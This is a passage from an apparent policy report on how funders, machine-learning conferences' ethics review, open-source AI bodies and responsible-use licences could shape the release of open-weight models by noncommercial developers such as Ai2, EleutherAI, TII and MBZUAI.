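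Nathan Lambert started the ATOM Project, a campaign for "American Truly Open Models", in August 2025, while he was still at Ai2, because Chinese open models had overtaken American ones. It calls for at least one American laboratory with 10,000 or more leading chips to train open models. At $2 an hour, 10,000 H100s cost about $175 million a year, more than Ai2's whole five-year award. They could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under ten months. Donors and agencies that paid for such a laboratory would create the first American nonprofit above the state thresholds, and they could set its release rules before it hired anyone.

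A condition works only if the developer can't easily find the money elsewhere. Ai2 could hardly replace $152 million, but EleutherAI could probably replace a $50,000 grant within weeks. Several funders would therefore have to ask for the same tests. The handful of foundations that support AI safety could realistically do this, but Nvidia is much less likely to join because it sells more chips when more people train models. These funders also have no influence over sovereign money. Abu Dhabi's government funds TII and MBZUAI, and it could also fund a foreign laboratory that disliked NSF's terms.

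Volunteers may one day be able to train models without a large funder. Nous Research runs Psyche, a network for training one model on machines in many places. Training normally requires the chips to be in one building because they exchange huge amounts of data after every step. On Psyche, each participant works on its own batch of text and sends the others a heavily compressed summary of how to change the model, which is small enough for an ordinary internet connection. A blockchain, a shared public ledger, records who takes part.

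In May 2025 Nous began training a 40-billion-parameter model this way. The planned 20 trillion tokens would take about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as K2-V2. Nous published unfinished versions of the model. Its 36-billion-parameter Hermes 4.3, released that December, started from ByteDance's weights and used Psyche only for post-training. Another network, Templar, completed a larger run than any on Psyche. Its 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B, described in March 2026, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is a fifth of the compute used for K2 Horizon's flagship and about 0.5% of the American threshold.

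Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the largest decentralised training runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. At that rate, one would pass 10²⁶ operations in early 2028, though it would need far more participants than any network has attracted. Participants run servers with data-centre chips, many of them presumably rented, so a cloud company could still refuse to take part. Someone also has to choose the data, write the code and start the run. For Psyche's main model, that was Nous, an identifiable company with investors.

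## Studies of conference ethics review and impact statements

Researchers who need little funding, or who can replace one funder with another, still want to publish at the same few conferences. The three largest in machine learning are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and a smaller one, COLM, has covered language models since 2024. Computer science departments treat a paper at one of these much as biology departments treat a journal article, so it counts towards a doctorate, a job or a promotion. Reviewers read each paper before the conference accepts it, so authors have a strong reason to answer their objections.

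The kinds of institutions this report covers publish at these conferences. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) found in *AI Ethics Statements* that 61% of the 1,898 papers at NeurIPS 2020 came entirely from academics and another 32% from academics working with companies. ETH Zurich contributed to 51 papers and EPFL to 30, five years before the two universities released Apertus.

Conferences have persuaded most authors to write something about the risks of their work. But no conference is known to have stopped a noncommercial developer from releasing a model, and the best-known models were online before anyone accepted a paper about them.

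### From a statement to a checklist

In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a section on its broader impact, covering good and bad consequences for society. The section did not count towards the page limit, and researchers with theoretical papers could write that it did not apply.

The NeurIPS organisers gave conflicting signals about the consequences of a bad statement. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, note that one official page ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its statement, while another allowed rejection on ethical grounds. Computational Complexity (2021), a blog on theoretical computer science, quotes the organisers as saying that 22 ethics reviewers saw only papers with strong technical reviews and an ethical objection. There were 13 such papers. Prunkl, Ashurst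 and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, report that the conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed a problematic dataset. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation*, write that rejection purely on ethical grounds became possible only in 2021, which is hard to reconcile with the four earlier rejections.

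NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section after one year and replaced it with a checklist. Authors now had to say whether they had discussed possible negative effects on society, and to answer many other questions about reproducibility and good scientific practice. NeurIPS (2021) wrote in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that it took some of the wording from an existing reproducibility checklist. Discussion of harm now counted towards the page limit. Authors got an extra page to compensate, but they could fill it with results instead. In 2023 the conference added a code of ethics.

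### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS (2026) sets out the current process in its *Main Track Handbook*, and NeurIPS (2026) gives the timetable in its *Call for Ethics Reviewers*:

1. Authors complete the checklist and attach it to the paper. The conference tells reviewers that answering "no" is typically not a reason to reject.
2. A reviewer, or the area chair who supervises the reviewers, flags a paper that may violate the code of ethics.
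3. Ethics reviewers comment on up to five papers each, mostly within a two-week period in July, and suggest changes.
4. The authors reply, and the ordinary reviewers take the comments into account.
5. In extreme cases, the program chairs reject the paper on ethical grounds. Ethics reviewers can't do so themselves. In past cases the conference invited the authors to revise and resubmit.

Two provisions of the code apply directly to open models. The first is that models with a high risk of misuse "should be released with necessary safeguards", for example by making users accept a code of conduct before they get access. This provision has little force because the code doesn't define high risk or name a test for it, and users can ignore the code of conduct they accepted once they have the weights. The second is that researchers who release a model should also make available what others need to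 examine it, including the code, weights and training settings. Ai2 and MBZUAI do this more thoroughly than almost anyone.

ICML reviewers can also flag a paper, and the 2026 form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), has categories for bias, inappropriate applications, research practice, privacy and security, and legal compliance. A reviewer worried about biological weapons would probably choose "inappropriate applications", for which the form's example is human rights. In its 2025 guidance, ICML tells authors who train on copyrighted material to address this in their impact statement. Since 2024, ICML's paper template has included a sentence that authors can use if they have nothing to say about impact.

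ICLR has a similar flag and publishes every submission with its reviews, including rejected papers. Under COLM's first template, authors could add an ethics statement of up to a page, which reviewers assess if the paper raises ethical issues. The main computational linguistics conferences share a checklist, and ACL Rolling Review, which manages their reviewing, mentions "gated release of models" in its guidance as one way to reduce risk. None of these provisions requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities before publishing weights.

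### What authors wrote in 2020

Most authors complied with the 2020 requirement, but their impact statements were short. Ashurst and colleagues extracted the statement from every accepted paper and found an average length of 169 words. About 10% of authors opted out overall, compared with 25% of those working on theory. Statements contained an average of 4.6 words related to "positive" and 3.6 related to "negative". Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is crude, since an author can describe a benefit without using any such word.

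The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use, and OpenAI withheld the model's weights. But the company had been cautious about releases since GPT-2, before the requirement existed, so the statement probably reflects that caution rather than causing it.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 randomly chosen impact statements and sorted their contents by theme. Efficiency came up in 30%, bias in 24%, robustness in 21% and privacy in 19%. About 6% mentioned making technology available to more people, nearly always as a benefit. One team argued that its method was unlikely to help anyone misuse technology that was "already available to anyone". Ai2 made a similar argument when it released its first OLMo model. About 21% of the statements recommended ways to use AI safely or effectively, but many that suggested a precaution didn't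 specify who should take it.

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted to NeurIPS that year. Most of those who submitted had spent less than two hours on their broader impact statement, and more than 75% believed that reviewers ignored it. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others said that the exercise had made them think. The survey was anonymous and open to anyone online, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

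Studies of impact statements can show which harms authors recognise and how willing they are to mention them, but not whether anyone changed a project. Nanayakkara and colleagues concluded that most authors probably wrote their statements late in their projects, partly because many were already well advanced when NeurIPS announced the requirement.

### How often conferences flag and reject papers

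Organisers' reports describe what happened after reviewers raised an objection.

| Conference | Papers flagged | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | 13 sent to ethics reviewers | 4 rejected, 7 accepted with conditions |
| NAACL 2021 | About 150 | 7 accepted with conditions, 1 of them later rejected |
| NeurIPS 2021 | 265 of 9,122 (2.9%) | 8 accepted with conditions, 1 rejected |
| NeurIPS 2022 | 474 of 10,858 (4.4%) | 4 dataset papers recommended for rejection or conditions |
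| NeurIPS 2023 | 502 of 13,321 (3.8%) | Not reported |

The figures for NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, come from *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021). The table's count for NeurIPS 2022 comes from *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process* (NeurIPS, 2023). The original report, *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022), gave a count of 500.

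None of these rejections is known to have involved the release of a model's weights. Many of the serious cases involved data about people, such as faces collected without consent. The conference rejected only one main-track paper on ethical grounds in 2021, and it did so because the authors could not have made the necessary changes before the final deadline.

Reviewers are also inconsistent about which papers they flag. In *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) report an experiment in which two committees separately reviewed the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The expected overlap from random flagging was 0.6 papers, so the committees did agree somewhat, but a paper flagged by one had only a 13% chance of being flagged by the other. An author who objects to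 an ethics review can submit the paper to another conference, where it will probably not be flagged again.

When two ethics reviewers read a flagged paper in 2021, they disagreed about whether it had an ethical issue about 26% of the time, and both found no issue about 35% of the time. Some reviewers had flagged papers only because the results were badly presented. In 2022, technical reviewers flagged 115 main-track papers without choosing a category, and the organisers found no apparent problem in 103 of them.

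### Whether authors changed the research

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring what authors do after their paper receives an ethics flag. The researchers collected 47,893 ICLR submissions and found 2,498 with a flag. The yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The researchers traced 446 of these to later public versions and compared each version with the original submission by hand.

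| Change related to the ethical concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mostly wording | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mostly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mostly methods | 5 | 1% |

Only 17% changed how they did the research. "Procedures" includes consent and outside oversight as well as decisions about releasing or restricting access to data and models. A release decision could therefore have changed in at most 71 papers (16%), and probably in far fewer.

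Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Three of the 25 researchers invited to an interview accepted. One said review was closer to a "coin flip" than a reason to change the research. Another had rewritten the introduction and recruited 5,000 participants for more annotation, but still described review as an editorial process.

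The 17% may make ethics review look less effective than it is, because some flags are mistaken and require no change. At NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers judged 35% of flags unfounded. If the same were true of the ICLR flags, and all the real changes were among the rest, the share of well-founded flags followed by a real change would be about 26%. The study also leaves out any authors who abandoned a project because of a flag or restricted a release so that no public version appeared. On the other hand, it has no comparison group of unflagged papers. Authors often change their methods between submissions, so some of the 76 might have made the same changes without an ethics review.

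### When the models went online

A conference can influence a model's release only if it receives the paper before the model is released. The next table compares the date each model became available to download with the date its paper appeared at a conference or in a journal.

| Model | Developer | Weights public | Reviewed publication | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | February 2022 | ACL workshop, May 2022 | 3 months |
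| Pythia | EleutherAI | By April 2023 | ICML, July 2023 | At least 3 months |
| Falcon-40B | TII | May 2023 | NeurIPS, December 2023 (training data only) | 7 months |
| OLMo | Ai2 | February 2024 | ACL, August 2024 | 6 months |
| Evo | Arc Institute | February 2024 | *Science*, November 2024 | 9 months |
| OLMo 2 | Ai2 | November 2024 | COLM, October 2025 | 11 months |

In every case, the developers published the weights before a conference or journal accepted the paper. K2 Horizon's technical report came out after the model, so no conference could have reviewed it before the release. The Apertus team also released its model with a public report without waiting for a conference.

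NeurIPS allows authors to post a paper online before or during review. It warns that "aggressive advertising" of a paper under review may break its rule on anonymous reviewing, but it has no comparable rule about publishing a model's weights, even if the model is dangerous.

Rejecting a paper wouldn't remove the model it describes. NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication status, restrict the authors' future participation, and inform other conferences and the authors' employers, but none of its listed penalties takes a model's weights offline. Informing the employer makes sense when a student has broken a university's rules, but it would achieve nothing if the employer were Ai2 or MBZUAI and had itself decided to release the model.

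Researchers who release a large model also depend less on conferences for academic recognition than those who write an ordinary paper, because others can use the model and cite its technical report on the day they appear. When conferences do add to that recognition, they often favour openness. ACL, the leading computational linguistics conference, made open science and open models its special theme in 2024 and gave OLMo the award for best paper on that theme.

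Conferences have more influence over releases that haven't happened yet. In 2021 some NeurIPS ethics reviewers recommended limits on distributing data or code. A doctoral student who hasn't yet released a small biological model might accept such a limit to get a paper published. This could matter because small models can be at the frontier in biology, but many papers about them go to journals with their own rules.

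NeurIPS also tells authors not to use datasets that their creators have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them, and in 2021 the organisers searched submissions for the names of several such datasets. A similar rule for models would reduce the citations a developer gets from a dangerous release, even after the model is public. It would not stop people from misusing the model. The current rule also applies only if the creator withdraws the dataset voluntarily.

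### Habits and box-ticking

Defenders of ethics review expect it to work mainly by educating researchers, and Bengio and colleagues called the process "educational, not prohibitive". In *NAACL Ethics Review Process Report-Back* (NAACL, 2021), the ethics chairs hoped that reviewers would come to consider social impact as routinely as clarity. On this view, a student who has to think about misuse for every paper may later run a laboratory and ask for safety tests without being told to. Luccioni and colleagues report that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford said the NeurIPS process helped prompt their own ethics reviews. This evidence comes from the people who ran the process, but it describes an effect that comparing two versions of a paper would miss.

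At Stanford, researchers applying for certain university grants must describe their project's risks to society, and a panel responds before the university releases the money. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, argue that conferences act too late, after researchers have settled on their data and models. In their survey, 58% of the researchers said the review had influenced their project's design. That is more than three times the share of ICLR papers with real changes, although people usually describe their own behaviour more favourably than a comparison of documents would.

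Recent evidence casts doubt on the idea that authors will take risk more seriously after several years of writing about it. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed 3,214 checklists from EMNLP 2025, another computational linguistics conference. They classified 53% of main-track authors as dismissing the potential risks of their work. When authors answered "no" to a question that required an explanation, 45% wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing. In 281 of the 1,809 main-track checklists, authors contradicted themselves, for example by saying that they had created no data or software and then that they had documented it.

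Some of these findings are less alarming than they sound. Jinnath and Zhao analysed only 223 "no" answers to the question about risks, so most of the 53% probably ticked "not applicable", which can be correct for a paper on grammar. A short explanation, such as "we release no model", can also be complete. The contradictions are better evidence of carelessness, because no honest reading of the form allows them.

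*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a field where generated songs could put musicians out of work. Many authors wrote no statement, and others failed to discuss the ethical implications of their work. The paper says long checklists make researchers think that ethics is "about bureaucracy". It recommends collecting statements a week before the paper deadline, which might improve the writing but would still be after the model was trained.

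Others object that reviewers shouldn't judge ethics at all. After the 2020 rejections, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos asked, "How do we guard against ideological biases in such reviews?" New Vision Tech News' *scientific conferences in the business of policing the perceived ethics* (2020), a repost of press coverage, also carries a reply from Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Accenture's work on responsible AI. She said that such critics were dismissing qualitative work because they had no skill in it. She defended the expertise of ethics reviewers but didn't explain why they so often disagree with one another. Luccioni and colleagues recognised a related problem, that laws and ethical standards differ between countries. They decided not to require approval from an institutional ethics board because many researchers have no access to one.

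A rule about procedure would leave less room for bias than a judgement about whether a model is good for the world. NeurIPS already expects authors who experiment on human participants to have followed their institution's approval process. Reviewers read the paper after the experiment is over, but researchers get approval beforehand because they know they will be asked about it and because universities and funders also demand it. Conferences could likewise ask anyone submitting a paper on an open model for dated results of dangerous-capability tests completed before the weights were published. Reviewers would only have to check a date and a report, which they could do in two weeks.

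Such tests need little chip time, so cost would rarely be a good reason to skip them. Authors could avoid the rule by submitting elsewhere unless the main conferences adopted it together. As a partial remedy, Nishi and colleagues propose requiring authors to disclose earlier flags confidentially when they resubmit. Ai2, EleutherAI and the Swiss universities would probably comply, since their researchers publish regularly at these conferences. Abu Dhabi could still launch a model for national prestige without submitting a paper about it.

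## What open-source AI bodies and licences have coordinated

Noncommercial developers also meet companies in standing organisations that write common rules for AI or campaign for open models. These bodies have produced a definition of open-source AI, graded safety tests and free software for finding images of child abuse. No public record shows any of them agreeing to withhold a model. The closest is a 2023 recommendation that developers restrict access to frontier models before considering open release.

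### Who belongs and who pays

The AI Alliance is the largest of these groups, with more than 200 member organisations. IBM and Meta launched it in December 2023, and the founding members listed by ExecutiveGov include MBZUAI, ETH Zurich and EPFL. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic did not join at launch, as ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* pointed out. A promise made within the AI Alliance would therefore not have covered most frontier companies.

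Ai2 belongs to other bodies alongside some of those companies. It is a partner of the Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit founded in 2016 that started with grants from six technology companies, four of which now belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Companies supplied 53% of PAI's revenue and philanthropy 47%, according to its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). The US standards agency, NIST (2024), also listed Ai2, Anthropic and Amazon among the first members of its AI Safety Institute Consortium.

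The table covers seven bodies. "None confirmed" doesn't rule out a recent or junior member.

| Body | Founders and funders | Members among Ai2, EleutherAI, TII, MBZUAI, Nous and the Swiss universities | Main results | Power to refuse, certify or expel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alliance | IBM and Meta; dues and donations | MBZUAI, ETH Zurich and EPFL at launch | Working groups on safety tools and policy; Project Tapestry | Admits members by invitation |
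| Linux Foundation's AI groups | Linux Foundation; company dues | None confirmed | Model Openness Framework; a shared home for PyTorch | Accepts or refuses software projects |
| Open Source Initiative | Software developers, in 1998; sponsors and grants | None confirmed | Open Source AI Definition | Approves software licences; can dispute a model's label |
| MLCommons | Companies and academics, in 2020; dues | None confirmed | MLPerf speed tests; AILuminate safety test | Can reject results that break its rules |
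| Partnership on AI | Companies, academics and civil society | Ai2 | Guidance on releasing models | None over releases |
| ROOST | Technology companies and foundations | None confirmed | Free software for content moderation | None over releases |
| Current AI | French government, foundations and companies | Gives grants instead of having members | Grants for public-interest AI | Can refuse money |

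The AI Alliance can turn applicants away because membership is by invitation only, according to its *Join our community* page. None of the seven is known for expelling a developer over an unsafe release.

MLCommons has done the most to make safety results comparable. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, which grades chatbots on their answers to requests in 12 categories of harm, including weapons of mass destruction. MLCommons keeps some prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. In the first results, Ai2's OLMo was the only model to receive the lowest grade, "Poor", although Ai2 had built it for research. The grade came after OLMo's release and had no consequences for it. AILuminate measures whether a model gives harmful answers, so an open model's good grade may no longer apply after fine-tuning.

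ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) began at the Paris summit in February 2025. Its founding partners included Eric Schmidt, Discord, OpenAI, Google and Roblox (ROOST, 2025), and it started with $28 million, according to François in *Launching ROOST*. The partners made an unusually concrete promise to use the shared tools and contribute code back, as Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* reported. In June 2026 ROOST released Coop 1.0, free child-safety software for online platforms, and announced work on guardrails for AI models with the Canadian institute Mila. In November it launched a study of how accurately existing tools detect child abuse material. ROOST's home page, *Safety for Everyone*, lists none of the noncommercial developers as partners.

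Current AI resembles the funders that already support open models. It launched at the same summit with about $400 million, and the components it funds must be open, accessible and auditable, according to Granted AI, a grant-listing site. It has not published a schedule of open calls.

### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998. It spent two years on an equivalent for AI and released it on 28 October 2024, as BigDATAwire's *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data* (2024) reported. For a system to qualify, its developer must let anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose, and must publish the weights, the code and what the definition calls "data information".

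Most of the dispute was about that last item. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* describes it as enough detail for a skilled person to "recreate a substantially equivalent system using the same or similar data". OSI also expects developers to share all the training data they legally can, but a model can qualify even if some of its data stays private.

Critics wanted developers to release all their training data. Techzine's *Open-source definition of AI is here, but data remains point of discussion* summarises their argument that outsiders can't fully reproduce a model, or check it for security problems, without seeing that data. The objection is serious because some checks, such as searching K2 Horizon's training data for leaked test questions, need the actual text and not a description of it.

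OSI's defenders replied that developers often could not legally follow a stricter rule. As an article on All Things Open explains, European copyright law lets developers train on some protected works but not redistribute them. A rule requiring publication would also permanently exclude models trained on medical records. The Open Source Initiative added that such a rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. K2 Horizon supports that reply, since even MBZUAI left out some of its training data and would fail a rule requiring developers to publish everything themselves.

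Others rejected a single pass-or-fail standard. In ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say*, Peter Zaitsev, the founder of the software company Percona, said OSI should have helped define a spectrum of openness. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework defines three classes, from a model with open weights and basic documentation to a complete scientific release. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* was more favourable to OSI's definition, partly because many AI developers already call their work open source and OSI looks after that term.

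Bradley Kuhn, a longtime free-software advocate, ran for OSI's board in 2025 on a promise to repeal its Open Source AI Definition. OSI excluded him and an ally from the results because they had not signed its board agreement as written.

OSI's definition largely described what noncommercial developers such as Ai2 and EleutherAI already did. While drafting it, OSI tested existing models against it. EleutherAI's Pythia, Ai2's OLMo, two models from LLM360 and Google's T5 passed, while Meta's Llama 2 and models from Microsoft, Mistral and xAI failed. Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data* explains that Meta's later Llama models still don't qualify because Meta reveals little about their data and uses its own licence. There is little sign that the definition persuaded a large company to publish more.

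OSI's definition of open-source AI would neither greatly hinder nor much help an agreement on restraint. It doesn't oblige anyone to release a model, and a developer that withholds one loses only the right to call it open source. A laboratory can also keep secret the documents it filters out, because OSI asks for information about the data that went into the model. But it would have to publish its filtering method and its training code, including the code for the later stages of training, because the definition is designed to cover a model only if somebody else could build something close to it.

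### The Partnership on AI's advice on open release

The Partnership on AI (PAI) started consulting experts in April 2023 and published draft guidance on 24 October, a week before Britain hosted the first AI safety summit. Partnership on AI (2023) named contributors from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none from Ai2, EleutherAI or the other noncommercial developers. All eight people who endorsed the draft in the announcement held or had held a position in PAI.

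*PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, from Partnership on AI, lets a developer choose one of three levels of capability and one of four types of release, then gives a list of practices for that combination, divided into a suggested minimum and further recommendations. The website has no such list for developers that want to publish a frontier model's weights. It advises them to "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" and suggests that open release may become viable later, once they have demonstrated adequate safeguards.

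PAI came close to asking developers to withhold a model, but it didn't say what would count as adequate, how long to wait or who should decide. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta and was vice-chair of PAI's board, praised the draft as one of the most comprehensive frameworks for open release. Nine months later, Meta announced Llama 3.1 405B, called it the first frontier-level open model and published its weights the same day. PAI could object only through a public statement.

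The questions used to identify a frontier model are also outdated. A single "yes" can be enough, and one question is whether the provider lets the model execute commands or act directly in the real world. That was rare in 2023, but ordinary coding agents now do it, including those people can train with Ai2's SERA recipe. Read literally, the guidance implies that Ai2 should restrict access to a small agent that is far less capable than frontier models.

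Partnership on AI (PAI) had promised an update for spring 2024. That year it held a workshop with GitHub, and Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024) wrote it up in July in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*. PAI's expanded *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) came out in November. It has one checklist for open models below the frontier and two for frontier models that the developer keeps under its own control, but still none for open frontier models.

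The open checklist suits noncommercial developers well, and it names Ai2's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia among the models it covers. Under the checklist, developers should filter their training data, give outside testers access and try fine-tuning the model to bring out harmful behaviour before release. The published safety results for Olmo 3 and K2 Horizon don't seem to include the fine-tuning test.

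PAI also suggested that hosting services, the websites where people download models, could check a model's documentation and safety tests before accepting an upload. It warned that this might make the service legally more like a publisher and would fit poorly with projects that develop a model in public from the start. Still, a host can refuse a model, which none of the seven bodies can do. In 2022 Hugging Face, the main host, disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a version of EleutherAI's GPT-J that someone had trained on posts from an extremist message board. People who had already downloaded the file kept it, so a check before upload would work much better than a later removal.

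The project seems to have faded after that. The newest item on Partnership on AI's *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* page is a 26 November 2024 article on what the European Union could learn from the guidance. By then companies were writing the safety frameworks they had promised at Seoul, and the EU was preparing rules backed by fines, so developers probably had less use for a voluntary checklist.

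### BLOOM's responsible-use licence

BigScience tried to control what people did with its model by contract. It released BLOOM in July 2022 under a Responsible AI License, or RAIL, hoping to combine open science with responsible use. The licence works in four steps:

1. Anyone may download, use and modify the model for free, including for business.
2. By using it, they accept 13 restrictions. They may not break the law with it, exploit children, give medical advice or let it make fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights, among other things.
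3. Anyone who passes on BLOOM or a modified version has to include the same restrictions in their own terms, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains.
4. If someone breaks the terms, the licensor can ask a court to stop the use or award damages.

The restrictions don't name biological weapons or cyberattacks, so the general ban on illegal use would have to cover them. Some of the other terms were very broad. yjernite invited comments for BigScience in *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, and one user objected to a clause that required people using generated text "in any context", from articles to tweets, to state clearly that a machine had written it.

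Many developers quickly copied the approach, which required no treaty or membership fee. BigScience turned its terms into a general licence, OpenRAIL-M, and the developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion adapted it, according to RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*. In a 2023 survey of 39,000 model repositories, licences of this kind were the second most common category.

BLOOM's restrictions appear hard to enforce, and there is no known court case over a breach. Usually only the rights holder, or someone it appoints, can sue, and BigScience was a temporary collaboration of about a thousand researchers with no obvious budget for lawsuits. It would also have had to discover the misuse first. Stable Diffusion's version of the licence gave the licensor the right to restrict the model remotely, but nobody can do that to a downloaded file.

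A licence can still deter people without a lawsuit. Companies employ lawyers to read the terms, and a bank that wanted to use BLOOM for automated loan decisions might well have chosen another model. But someone willing to commit a serious crime won't worry about breaching a contract. The licence was therefore most effective with cautious commercial users, who were the least likely to cause the harms that governments worry about most.

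Later developers had several reasons to choose Apache 2.0. OSI doesn't accept limits on how people may use a system, so BLOOM and TII's Falcon failed its trial mainly because of their licences. Restrictions from different licences can conflict when someone combines models or datasets. PAI recommended responsible-use licences but warned that they might push users towards less restricted models and so reduce investment in the safest ones. Rankings such as the Openness Index also give higher scores to permissive terms.

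Ai2 tried restrictive licences and gave them up. In 2023 it wrote its own family of licences, called ImpACT, and used one for Dolma, the dataset behind OLMo, before moving Dolma to a standard open-data licence in April 2024. It now publishes its models under Apache 2.0 and asks, but does not require, users to follow its responsible-use guidelines. TII is the exception among the noncommercial developers. For Falcon 2 and later models, it adapted the Apache text and added an acceptable-use policy.

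### Why standards are easier to agree on than delays

A shared test or definition becomes more useful as more developers adopt it. If ten laboratories report AILuminate grades, an eleventh gains by doing the same because readers can then compare its model with the rest, which a private scale would not allow. Shared software also becomes more useful as more people use it, since each new user may fix a fault that affects everyone.

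An agreement to withhold models creates the opposite incentive, since each developer gains more by publishing when the others wait. These bodies have no penalties or payments to offset that gain. Rival companies that agreed through a trade association to delay their products could also be accused under competition law of running a cartel, so the association's lawyers would want a government to approve the arrangement first.

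These bodies also make most decisions by consensus among members with different interests. A company with a closed model may welcome a delay in releasing open ones, while Meta or IBM may not. Guidance that offers each member an acceptable option can pass more easily than a rule that would block a member's release.

### Whether to build on these bodies

The best reason to use existing forums is that noncommercial developers already trust some of them. Ai2 is a partner of PAI, the Swiss universities and MBZUAI helped found the AI Alliance, and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI took part in an Open Source Initiative workshop on training data. These developers would probably be more willing to consider a testing rule from people who share their commitment to openness than the same rule from OpenAI.

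MLCommons can also test models from developers that belong to no such body, such as TII and Nous Research, because it can download the models without the developers signing anything. It could add a test that uses secret questions to measure a model's dangerous knowledge before and after fine-tuning. MLCommons is a partner of Partnership on AI, and its executive director, Rebecca Weiss, sits on the AI Alliance's board, so its results would reach both groups. A developer that wanted a grade on release day would have to give MLCommons the weights early, and a funder or regulator could require that grade.

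The case against is strongest for the AI Alliance, because it exists to promote open AI. In June 2025 it split into a research charity and a trade association for advocacy (AI Alliance, 2025). On the association's membership page, the Alliance warns that regulation could block open models and that "the other side is well-organized and well-funded". Members' dues fund a campaign aimed at Congress and federal agencies. Top-tier members get a seat on the policy steering committee, and second-tier members can vote for it. Nonprofits aligned with industry can join at the lowest tier, which gives them neither a seat nor a vote. Such an association could reasonably help to write a test, but it would be a poor judge of whether a member should release a model.

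Noncommercial developers have also lost influence in the charity. ETH Zurich was supposed to have a seat on its board, but AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still showed that seat as "to be announced" in April 2026 and no longer listed it by August. An IBM employee chairs the board.

Bodies funded by companies don't always favour openness, however. PAI gets more than half its revenue from companies, and it gave the most cautious advice of these bodies on open frontier models. Several of the companies it consulted sell access to closed models and would benefit if open competitors delayed their releases. Ai2 or EleutherAI could fairly ask whether such advice protects the public or the companies' sales. Access Now, a digital rights group, left PAI in 2020 and said it had not seen the partnership change its member companies' attitudes.

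The AI Alliance is also becoming a developer through *Project Tapestry*, in which it wants institutions in many countries to train one shared model and adapt it for their own use. Each site trains on its own data and sends only model weights to the others. On 1 September 2026 the Alliance announced a first result from four sites in India, Australia and the United States. The sites had to exchange weights often, since halving the number of exchanges made the result about a third worse. The Alliance plans a small model by the end of 2026 and an attempt at frontier scale from summer 2027, if it can find enough money, data and computing power.

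Tapestry would be very hard to restrain once it reached that scale. No single authority controls the training run, and every partner has a right to make a version that it fully owns. Several institutions would hold the weights before anyone had tested the finished model. The current work covers training across sites, cultural alignment and data governance, but not tests for dangerous capabilities. The partners are still settling the project's governance and legal form, so they could agree now on who tests each version and who can stop the exchange of weights. That would be much easier while the model is small and nobody has a reason to keep it.
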